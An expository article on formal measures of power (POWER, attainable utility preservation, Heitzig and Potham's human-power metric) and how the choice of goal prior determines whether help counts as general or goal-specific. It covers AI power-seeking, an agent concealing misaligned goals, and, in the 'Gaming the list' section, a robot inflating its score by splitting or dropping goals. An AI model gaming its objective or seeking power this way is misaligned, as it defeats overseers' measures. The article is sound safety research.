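# Telling general capability from goal-specific help in formal measures of power

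## Two kinds of help an agent can receive

Formal measures of power quantify an agent's ability to achieve goals, usually by averaging that ability over many goals the agent might have. They come from research on artificial intelligence, where an agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve something, such as a robot, a chess program or a person. Researchers built them mainly to study why agents with quite different goals might all try to gain resources or influence, but the same measures can also distinguish changes that help with many goals from changes that help with only a few. Money and faster thinking help with almost any goal, whereas a gearbox that fits one model of tractor helps only an agent whose plans involve that tractor. This difference appears only across the other goals the agent might have had, because the gearbox and the money to buy one may seem equally useful for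 ploughing a field with that tractor.

An *intervention* is any change to an agent or its surroundings whose effect on the agent's ability to reach goals we want to judge. It need not be intentional, so a flood can be an intervention. An intervention is *capability-raising* if it helps with all or most of the goals the agent might have, and *goal-specific* if it helps with only one or a few.

### Means that serve almost any end

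This distinction builds on the older idea of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different ends have reason to use some of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrated the point with a robot whose only aim is to play chess. More efficient algorithms would improve its performance from then on, space, time, matter and free energy would also help, and it could not play if someone switched it off. The same reasoning would apply to almost any other aim.

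*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turns the observation into a thesis. It argues that some things, including better cognition, better technology and more resources, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals (goals it values for their own sake) and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. How useful these things are still depends on the agent's circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its brain because it has less need for cognition.

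Bostrom's "and so" joins two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow given the chance, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent may also pass up something useful because a cheaper option is available. The online encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco, which is more useful than no ticket to someone who wants to go there, but which that person will not buy if another seller charges $400. So an intervention can help with nearly every goal even if few agents would seek it out. Calling it capability-raising means only that it would help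 with many goals.

### Why leave the goal open?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are particularly interested in means that serve almost any end, because they expect to be unsure what an AI's ends will be. The philosopher Christian Tarsney sets out the reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Even if we know nothing about an agent's final goals except that it is minimally rational in choosing means to them, we can predict some of what it will pursue along the way. Many of the usual candidates (staying in operation, gathering resources, gathering information) look like forms of power. To conclude that this would lead to catastrophe, one must also assume that developers could not be very confident, before deploying an agent, that they had trained the tendency to pursue power out of it, and that a superhuman agent that valued power as a means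 would be a catastrophic danger to humanity. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for most final goals, and thinks that even this may predict less than people hope.

People may not know the goals of a machine they built. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out that we may know the environment in which a system will run but not the exact reward it will pursue, and that we may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. Inspecting a system may not reveal its goals either. Thorstad doubts that the existing arguments come close to supporting predictions of catastrophe, but he accepts that misaligned goals could escape detection to some degree, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and an agent with goals its makers would dislike may have reason to conceal them.

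The makers may also have written down the wrong goal. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of a robotic factory assistant with a faulty reward function. If the fault sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and lose little, but if the robot breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Spilt paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean factory floor. One can tell serious mistakes from trivial ones without knowing the correct reward function, by looking at how many of the candidate reward functions a mistake would interfere with.

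The reason to average a measure over goals is to tell general capability from goal-specific help. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, takes how well an agent can do from a given situation and averages it over reward functions. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to reach a set of auxiliary goals. Averaging over goals would be pointless if an agent's prospects under different goals were unrelated. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner argued informally that they are related because ability at one thing often rises and falls with ability at another. A dead agent can do neither, and a "speed power up" probably helps with both.

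### Objective impact and value impact

Turner drew the distinction informally in the illustrated essay *Value Impact*, before any of the formal work on dividing an effect between goals. The essay describes Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If every pebble on their planet turned to worthless obsidian, they would lose everything that mattered to them, while a human would hardly mind. Turner calls this *value impact*, which matters to agents with particular goals. An asteroid striking the Earth would matter to anyone there, including Pebblehoarders, because they couldn't collect pebbles if they were destroyed. This is *objective impact*, which matters to agents with almost any goal.

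The word "objective" can be slightly misleading here. Turner means that the impact does not depend on the agent's goals, but it can still depend on nearly everything else. A Pebblehoarder at home on its own planet loses nothing when the asteroid hits the Earth. Finding $100 helps the finder, whatever the finder wants, but leaves most of the universe as it was. One commenter on the essay observed that cash would be useless on a planet whose inhabitants trade in pebbles, and Turner agreed that the importance of resources depends heavily on context. Impact also depends on expectations, because it is always a difference from some baseline. In Turner's *Deducing Impact*, the news that the Sun will not explode has no impact on people who never thought it would, but it would have a very big impact on people who had grown up expecting the explosion.

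The commenters also found that the distinction is weakest in the middle, where an event matters to half of all possible agents, or to a tenth of them. Turner declined to draw a line there. Turner held that any natural impact affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, and that only contrived cases fall in between, such as a device that shuts down only those agents whose goals, written in code, begin with a zero.

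Turner's answer that "it should be intuitively obvious most of the time" seems too quick. Another commenter described getting a place on a PhD programme at Berkeley. The stipend would help almost anyone, but most of the benefit was learning about AI alignment and living near friends, which many agents would not care about. The commenter also gave a simpler example, a $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a chain of video-game shops, that the recipient cannot pass on to anyone else. The voucher helps with more than one goal but far fewer than most, and it is a realistic example. If such cases are common, intuition is not enough, and one has to specify which goals count and how much each of them gains.

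### Goals, weights and effects

A *goal* can take more than one mathematical form. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical rewards, it is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number $R(s)$ to each state $s$ of the environment. The agent does well if it collects a large total over time. Decision theorists more often use a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each final outcome. The simplest form is a set of desired states, which the agent achieves once the world is in one of them. We can turn this set into a reward function by giving 1 to each state in it and 0 to every other state; Turner and colleagues use the version with a single rewarded state. This changes the goal slightly, because the agent keeps receiving reward while it stays in the set, so staying there matters as well as getting there.

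The *goal family* is the set of goals the agent might have, $G = \{g_1, \dots, g_n\}$. The *goal prior* places a weight $w_i$ on each of them, with

$$w_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Some families are infinite, such as the set of all reward functions over a given set of states. For these, a probability distribution replaces the list of weights.

Now let an intervention happen, and write $e_i$ for its effect on the agent's ability to reach $g_i$, compared with what that ability would have been without it. The list of these effects is the *effect profile*:

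$$e = (e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n).$$

The profile records what the intervention does for each goal. The weight each goal gets in an overall verdict comes from a separate prior. Two people can therefore agree on every entry in the profile but disagree about the label, because one gives most of the weight to a goal that the other thinks is far-fetched.

### A processor, a jig and a refit

A workshop robot, for example, might have any one of four goals, each with a weight of one quarter: to drill a batch of brackets, assemble a pump, rebuild an engine, or build a boat. Each goal is a set of desired states, those in which the job is done, and a more capable robot finishes the job in fewer hours. At first, the four jobs take 10, 10, 20 and 40 hours.

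Three interventions are possible. The first is a faster processor. The robot can move only as fast as it can compute its next movement, so doubling its computing speed halves the time for every job. The second is a jig, a frame that holds each bracket in position under the drill. It cuts the time for the brackets to a sixteenth and doesn't affect the other jobs. The third is a refit of the workshop for small work, which brings the fine tools within reach and moves the hoists and heavy stands into storage. The brackets and the pump then take half as long, and the engine and the boat take twice as long.

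| Goal | Weight | Hours at the outset | With the processor | With the jig | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 1/4 | 10 | 5 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Pump | 1/4 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Engine | 1/4 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Boat | 1/4 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Most people would call the processor a general improvement and the jig a specific one without calculating anything. The refit is harder to classify. A robot whose goal turns out to be brackets or a pump gains exactly as much from the refit as from the processor, but a robot whose goal is an engine or a boat would have been better off without it. The refit helps with half the goals in the family and hurts with the other half, a kind of case Turner expected to be rare outside contrived examples. Four goals are far too few to test that expectation, but people do rearrange workshops, and the split didn't depend on any trick in how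 the goals were coded.

Classifying an intervention takes four steps. The first is to choose the goal family and the prior, which the example simply stipulates. The second is to score the effect on each goal. The comparison can depend on the unit: across the four jobs the processor saves 40 hours and the jig only 9.375, yet each produces four halvings, one on each goal for the processor and all on a single goal for the jig. The third step is to divide the effect profile into a part that all the goals share and a part that differs between them. The fourth is to assign a label. A *spread test* uses how unequal the effects are across the goals, while a *dominance test* uses whether every goal gains, or at least none loses. The refit fails both versions of the dominance test because the engine and the boat take longer. The jig fails if every goal must gain but passes if none may lose.

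## Choosing the goals and how much each counts

The workshop robot's list of four goals and their equal weights were both arbitrary, and changing either can reverse the verdict on the jig.

The jig speeds up only the brackets, so with equal weights it helps 25% of the prior weight. If the workshop mostly makes brackets, we might give brackets a weight of 0.85 and the other three jobs 0.05 each, and then the jig helps 85%. Splitting the bracket goal into several goals can have nearly the same effect, even if our beliefs about the robot stay the same. Suppose the brackets come in 13 sizes, the jig holds all of them, and we list each size as a separate goal. The family now has 16 goals, and with equal weights the jig helps 13 of them, or about 81% of the prior weight.

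| Prior | Processor helps | Jig helps | Refit helps | Refit hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on four jobs | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 on brackets, 0.05 on each other job | 100% | 85% | 90% | 10% |
| Equal weights on 16 goals, 13 of them brackets | 100% | 81.25% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.85 on the boat, 0.05 on each other job | 100% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| All the weight on brackets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
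| All the weight on the boat | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The processor halves the time for every job, so its label is the same whatever weights are chosen. Depending on the weights, the jig and the refit can count as helping with none of the goals, all of them, or any share in between.

If one goal has all the weight, the distinction between general and goal-specific help disappears, because only one entry in the effect profile counts and there is nothing to compare it with. If the robot will certainly be drilling brackets, the jig helps every goal it might have, just as the processor does. Turner and colleagues give another example for POWER, using a small test environment with a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. If the only goal in the family is to be in that state, that state has the highest possible POWER, although an agent there has no choices left.

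### Variants of the same goal

Giving every goal on a list equal weight favors goals that are divided more finely, even though it looks neutral. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) runs into this problem with a measure of human power intended as an objective for AI systems. The measure adds up how well a person could attain each goal on a list and takes the logarithm, so someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. One of the paper's axioms, neutrality, makes the score depend only on how many goals are attainable to each degree, not on which goals they are. Another requires that adding an unreachable goal leave the score unchanged.

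Adding impossible goals to the list therefore leaves measured power unchanged, but adding attainable ones raises it, even if the person's abilities stay the same. Someone who can certainly get any of the four workshop jobs done has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If we list each size of bracket as a separate goal, the same person has $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a hand-picked list of goals invites mistakes and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They suggest deriving the goals from the state space instead, in the simplest case by making each possible state a goal. This removes the arbitrary choice of goals, but the result then depends more heavily on how finely the world model divides the world into states, which is also arbitrary. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment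 and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If every state is a goal, a model that tracks each particle makes every arrangement of the dust a separate goal.

One could also keep the total weight on brackets at a quarter and split it equally among the 13 sizes. Each size then gets 1/52, and the jig again helps with 25% of the total weight. But somebody has to decide which goals are variants of one another, and the right answer can depend on the intervention. If the jig held only one size of bracket, listing the sizes separately would show that limit, which the original list did not.

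### Independent rewards for every state

Another way to avoid listing the goals is to draw them at random. In their worked examples, Turner and colleagues draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 gives the maximum-entropy prior, which assumes the least about the rewards within those limits.

A single draw averages 1/2, the larger of two draws averages 2/3, and the largest of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. An agent stuck in one state forever therefore has a POWER of 1/2, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has 2/3. The measure treats all states alike and gives more POWER to an agent with more options, which is roughly what people mean by power.

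The problem is again what counts as a state. Suppose a deterministic environment always gives the agent the same number of actions, and we add to each state's description a complete log of the actions chosen so far. No two histories then lead to the same state, and the future branches in the same way from every state. With independent rewards, all states therefore have equal POWER. This includes a state in which someone has locked the robot's arms in a box, provided the log keeps recording the movements it attempts. The robot is still helpless, but nearly all the goals in the new family are about the contents of the log, which the robot can control as well as before. Goals defined on finer observations raise the same problem.

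### Permuting the goals

Turner and colleagues don't assume independent rewards in their main theorems. They take any prior over reward functions and consider all the priors that result from permuting which states get which rewards. They call this collection the prior's *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" priors, in their sense, if in every orbit it is true for at least as many priors as the reverse comparison is.

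Suppose only the four finished jobs can carry reward. The orbit of the prior with 0.85 on brackets then contains four priors, each with a different job as the favourite. The jig helps more than half of the weight under only one of these priors, so three of the four count against calling it capability-raising. The processor helps more than half of the weight under all four. The refit does so under two, because it helps 90% of the weight when the favourite is brackets or the pump and 10% when the favourite is the engine or the boat.

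This works even for someone who is certain of the goal. The orbit of a prior with all its weight on brackets consists of four single-goal priors, and the count is still three to one against the jig. Considering the other goals the robot could have had lets us again distinguish general capability from goal-specific help, which we couldn't do with a single-goal prior alone.

However, counting the members of an orbit equally is still a way of weighting them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find the members that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

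Tarsney wants results that hold under every prior satisfying three conditions, which are meant to express ignorance of an agent's final goals. Goals here are utility functions over finitely many outcomes, with values from 0 to 1. The prior must be *symmetric*, so that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is. It must be *regular*, giving non-zero probability to every region of the space of utility functions with non-zero volume. It must also be *almost surely non-uniform*, giving probability zero to the functions that value all outcomes equally, because an agent with such a function has in effect no final goals.

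Independent uniform rewards satisfy all of these, but so do many other priors. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The original workshop list, with its equal weights, is symmetric but not regular, because it excludes any robot that assigns value to both a pump and a boat.

Symmetry is the hardest condition to justify by ignorance alone. It treats all the listed outcomes alike, but being ignorant gives us no reason to list them one way rather than another. If we count each size of bracket as a separate outcome, symmetry implies a probability of 13/16 that the agent's favourite outcome is a bracket. Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

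### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, that there is no general capability if all goals count equally. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the basic result is that all search algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over all functions $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ between two finite sets.

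A searcher in this setting doesn't know the function. It picks a point, sees the value there, and uses what it has seen to pick another point, never repeating one. Its performance depends only on the values it finds.

Four closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, can be filled in $2^4 = 16$ ways. One method opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the first box, then the second if the first contained a 1, or the fourth if it contained a 0. Adapting the order gives no advantage, because whatever was in the first box, exactly half of the remaining possibilities put a 1 in any given unopened box. More generally, for any method and any sequence of $m$ values, exactly $|\mathcal{Y}|^{|\mathcal{X}|-m}$ functions lead the method to find that sequence. All methods therefore find each sequence equally often, so any score based on the values has the same average for all of them.

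This result is about search methods, and it is compatible with much of what we would call general capability. The searcher has a 1/2 chance of finding a 1 after opening one box and a 3/4 chance after opening two. A faster processor that lets the searcher open more boxes before a deadline is therefore useful even under the uniform average, and only a cleverer order of opening them doesn't help. The theorem also doesn't conflict with POWER, which assumes an agent that already acts optimally and has nothing to discover by trial. Being able to reach more states raises POWER, as the averages of 1/2 and 2/3 show.

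The equality between methods also depends on a very special prior. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start from a sharpened version of the theorem. When every function in a finite set is equally likely, all methods have the same average performance if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in the set gives another function in the set. They then extend the theorem to unequal weights, where functions that are rearrangements of each other must have the same probability. Tarsney's symmetry requires the same thing. So if an agent's utilities come from a symmetric prior, and a searcher has to discover them by sampling outcomes one at a time, no sampling method is better than another on average.

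Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With the four boxes, we can group the 16 functions by how many 1s they contain, from none to four. The closed sets are the combinations of these five groups, so only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, report that the fraction is negligible in general. That count is a weak argument by itself, because it treats every set of functions as equally likely, which is just another uniform prior. They also argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form closed sets. Turning an oven's dial slightly usually changes the temperature slightly, but this would no longer be true if we scrambled the settings on the dial. A searcher can exploit this regularity as soon as smooth functions are more likely than their scrambled versions. The theorems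 also mostly fail for functions defined on the real numbers, where *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that they hold only in a few extreme cases.

### Simple goals and likely goals

A prior can favour structured functions without favouring any particular kind of structure. A uniform prior over functions puts the vast majority of its weight on functions that are nearly random. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes giving equal weight to computer programs instead. If we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so functions that a short program can compute get most of the weight.

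Giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions seems sensible. "Assemble a pump" has a much shorter description than a goal that gives an unrelated reward to every arrangement of screws on the floor. This weighting also gives little weight to most goals about action logs, since specifying an arbitrary sequence of $n$ yes-or-no actions takes about $n$ bits. Some goals about action logs still get substantial weight, because they have short descriptions too, such as "always choose the first action on the menu".

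The weights depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes each weight by at most a constant factor, which theorists can often ignore, but with only four jobs on the list that factor may determine the result. For example, a language with a one-word command for drilling brackets gives that job a large weight, so the jig scores very well. A simple goal is also not necessarily a likely one, since a system trained on a large and untidy collection of examples may end up with a goal that nobody could state briefly.

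The more direct approach is to estimate which goals the agent is likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest that possible human goals could come from the representations inside large language models, which would require statistical data about what people want but no data about the individual. They also mention replacing their plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the machine's current beliefs about the person's goals. Designers could then adjust how quickly those beliefs change to get anything between a machine that only empowers people and one that simply assists them.

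In the workshop example, such a machine has good reason to prefer the processor while it has no information about its user's plans. As it assigns more probability to the user wanting brackets, the jig becomes the better choice, because it divides the time by 16 and the processor divides it by only 2. Once the machine is certain, it has a single-goal prior and can no longer distinguish general capability from goal-specific help.

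A prior that follows the designers' intentions gives little weight to goals they failed to foresee. This is no great loss for a helpful assistant, but those goals matter most when judging the risk from an AI system whose goals may have gone wrong, so the prior has to leave some weight on goals that nobody intended.

### Verdicts that survive a change of prior

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list as a limitation that their numbers would change with a different family of goals. One could conclude that "capability-raising" only means useful for the goals the researcher happened to choose.

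That would go too far. The jig's share of the weight is the weight on brackets, so people who disagree about how to label it can check the order book. A verdict relative to a stated prior is informative, as any conditional statement is, but it can be no better than the reasons for the prior, and often there are none.

A verdict is stronger if it holds across a whole class of priors, but very few verdicts hold across every possible prior. An intervention helps more than half of the weight under every prior only if it helps every goal, because otherwise we could put all the weight on a goal it doesn't help. The processor meets this condition, but the jig gets no stable label, because one prior can put all the weight on goals it helps and another can put none there.

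If we exclude priors that put more than half of the weight on a single job, the jobs the jig helps with never carry more than half of the weight in total, so the jig is stably goal-specific. The jobs the refit helps with can still carry anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, which seems right, because the refit's value depends on what kind of work comes in. Tarsney accepts a similar limitation, since no ordering of situations by power that holds under all of Tarsney's priors can rank every pair of options.

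Stability does not solve the problem of splitting. If the 13 sizes of bracket are listed as separate goals with equal weights, no goal has more than 1/16 of the weight, well under the limit of one half, yet the jig helps with over 81% of the goals. The limit was meant for jobs, so we can't apply it until we have settled what counts as one job.

### Gaming the list

A person who describes interventions using a badly chosen family of goals will get misleading labels. The problem is worse if a machine is scored on the result and can influence the family. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn briefly that a robot maximising a measure of attainable goals can game the choice of those goals. They leave the analysis, and a proposed change of architecture to prevent this, to a companion manuscript.

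A robot scored in bits of human power could raise its user from 2 bits to 4 by making twelve new and different goals attainable, which might take years. It could also get the same gain by replacing "brackets" on the list with 13 sizes of bracket. Using an average instead of a sum would block this, but the robot could then improve its score by dropping the engine and the boat from the list.

Fixing the list of goals in advance would stop the crudest version of this problem, but it would not be enough if the robot also learned its own model of the world. The model determines which states count as different and which goals look attainable. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that faults in training the model, choosing how finely it divides the world, or choosing the goals could produce a convenient but inaccurate picture and so lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to break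 the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

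## Measuring power by what the agent can attain

After choosing a list of goals and their weights, we need a number for how well the agent can achieve each goal from its current state. This number is the goal's *attainable value*, and an intervention helps with a goal if it raises that value. Most measures of power combine the attainable values of all the goals into a single number. That number can rise by the same amount whether every goal's value rises a little or a few goals' values rise a lot, so we can't tell from it which kind of help the agent received.

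### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues define POWER for a *Markov decision process*, the usual reinforcement learning model of an agent that acts over time. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

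The agent receives the reward $R(s)$ for each time step it spends in state $s$. A *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The attainable value of the goal $R$ from state $s$ is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect to collect:

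$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

Tarsney points out that this assumes a lot about goals, because not every goal is a discounted sum of rewards collected along the way. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, where utility depends only on the final outcome and attainable value is the highest expected utility of any strategy. The difference hardly matters in the examples below, because the agent ends up in one place and stays there.

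### The formula for POWER

POWER averages attainable value over the goal prior, here a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, after two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The term $R(s)$ is the reward for the agent's current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent receives this reward whatever it does next, and so has no control over it.

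The factor in front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. The rewards that remain have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$, which sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor divides the total by this sum. Without it, the total could grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, an agent stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0.7 has $V^*_R - R(s) = 0.7\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives 0.7 again. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

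The maximum is inside the average, so the agent picks the best policy for each reward function separately. This assumes that the agent knows its goal, even though we don't. If it had to commit to a policy before learning its goal, and rewards were independent and uniform, it would average 1/2 in every state, however many options it had. Any average above 1/2 therefore comes from fitting the policy to the goal.

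POWER also depends on how much of its time an agent can spend in each state. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or alternate between that state and a second one, where it can't remain. With $\gamma$ close to 1, its POWER is about 7/12. That is more than the 1/2 of an agent with no choice, but less than the 2/3 of an agent that could stay in either state, because the first agent can spend at most half its time in the second state.

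### Opening a third door

Suppose a robot is in a one-way corridor that leads to two rooms. It can choose either room but can't leave it again. The rewards of the rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that what happens in the corridor has almost no effect on the robot's POWER. The robot goes to the better room, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If somebody opens a door to a third room, its POWER rises to 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

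The rise of 1/12 comes entirely from the goals that rank the new room above both of the others, so it does not show that the door made the robot generally more capable. By symmetry, these goals are one third of the reward functions. The other two thirds gain nothing, because a robot with one of those goals goes where it would have gone anyway. The goals that gain must therefore gain 1/4 on average, since $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$.

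An intervention of the opposite kind can produce the same rise in POWER. Suppose there are only two rooms, but the robot's faulty steering takes it to the wrong one a quarter of the time. If the better room is worth $a$ and the worse one $b$, the robot's expected value is $\tfrac34 a + \tfrac14 b$, which averages 7/12 across goals. Repairing the steering gives it $a$ for certain, and POWER rises to 2/3. The expected value under each goal rises by $(a-b)/4$, which is positive unless the two rooms are worth the same.

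| Intervention | POWER before | POWER after | Rise | Share of goals that gain | Average gain among those goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the third door | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Repairing the steering | 7/12 | 2/3 | 1/12 | all | 1/12 |

POWER can't distinguish these two interventions, although most people would say the repair made the robot more capable in general and the door gave it one more place to go. The contrast gets sharper as the number of rooms grows. If $n$ rooms are open, opening one more helps $1/(n+1)$ of the goals, by an average of $1/(n+2)$. With 99 rooms open, the next one helps one goal in a hundred, by about 0.01 on average.

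An increase in POWER can even leave an agent worse off for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, again with independent uniform rewards. The action that leads to the lower-POWER state is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. The higher-POWER state offers everything the other state does and more, but for most goals it is a detour. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of the attainable values, whereas the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

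A rise in average power therefore shows only that the gains outweigh the losses, not that the agent can do better on most goals. To check that, we have to look at the change in $V^*_R$ for each reward function before averaging.

### Counting attainable goals

POWER averages rewards from different goals, so the rewards must be on a common scale. If we multiplied one reward function by a hundred, the agent would behave the same way under that goal, but the goal would count a hundred times as much in the average. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by measuring probabilities of success instead. They introduced their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in the 2026 paper on a fair objective.

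For a goal $g$, given as a set of desired states, the *capability* $C_g(s)$ is how well the person can attain it from state $s$:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g,\\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is a recursion, so we can start from the terminal states and work backwards. The result is the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted for delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The expectation relies on a model of how the person would act while pursuing $g$, and this behaviour need not be optimal.

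*Individual power* combines the capabilities:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham simply chose a power function with an exponent $\zeta$ above 1, and called their choice of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary. In 2026 they derived the whole formula from seven axioms, two of which (neutrality between goals, and indifference to adding unreachable ones) came up earlier. The other five have the following roles.

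Power must vary continuously with each capability and rise whenever one of them rises. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation gives the person more power. Together with neutrality and indifference to unreachable goals, these conditions imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. They do not determine the function applied to each capability or the function applied to the sum.

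The axiom of *delay invariance* restricts the inner function. If one situation gives more power than another, it must still do so after we multiply every capability in both by the same discount factor. A power function $x^\zeta$ has this property because $\sum (\gamma C_g)^\zeta = \gamma^\zeta \sum C_g^\zeta$, so a common delay shrinks both totals in the same proportion. The axiom of *reliability*, described below, forces $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

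The logarithm comes from the axiom of *composition additivity*, which requires a person's power in two unrelated activities combined to equal the sum of their power in each. If the combined goals are all the pairs of one goal from each activity, the probabilities of success multiply, so the sum for the combined activity is the product of the two separate sums. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

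### Reliability and concentration

The reliability axiom requires power to increase whenever some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This reverses the Pigou-Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Heitzig and Potham reverse the principle across the goals of one person, but apply it in its usual direction when they add up power across people, because they don't want a machine to concentrate power in a few hands.

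Power can rise under this measure even when an intervention lowers the capability for one goal by as much as it raises the capability for another, which makes it hard to tell general capability from goal-specific help. Suppose a person has already attained one goal, which contributes $1^\zeta = 1$ to the sum, and has two others still open. (At least one goal is always attained in the 2026 version, because every state has to belong to some goal.) With $\zeta = 2$ and capabilities of 0.5 for both open goals, the person's power is $\log_2(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.585$ bits. If an intervention changes the capabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, power rises to $\log_2(1 + 0.36 + 0.16) = 0.604$ bits.

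| Capabilities for the two open goals | Their sum | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.604 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 and 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.963 | 0.680 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.138 | 0.782 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.138 | 0.799 |

Power can rise even when total capability falls, as it does when capability for the two goals changes from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.2. If two interventions add the same total capability, the one that puts it all into one goal scores higher (0.799 bits) than the one that splits it equally (0.782 bits). Other things being equal, an assistant that maximised this measure would therefore have a reason to help with one goal rather than both.

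Heitzig and Potham adopt the axiom because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose the two tosses lead to four different outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 1$, both people have $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. With $\zeta = 2$, the person with the certain outcomes still has 1 bit, but the person with the coin tosses has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits. Heitzig and Potham want machines to reduce uncertainty for people, and setting $\zeta$ above 1 gives the machines an incentive to do so.

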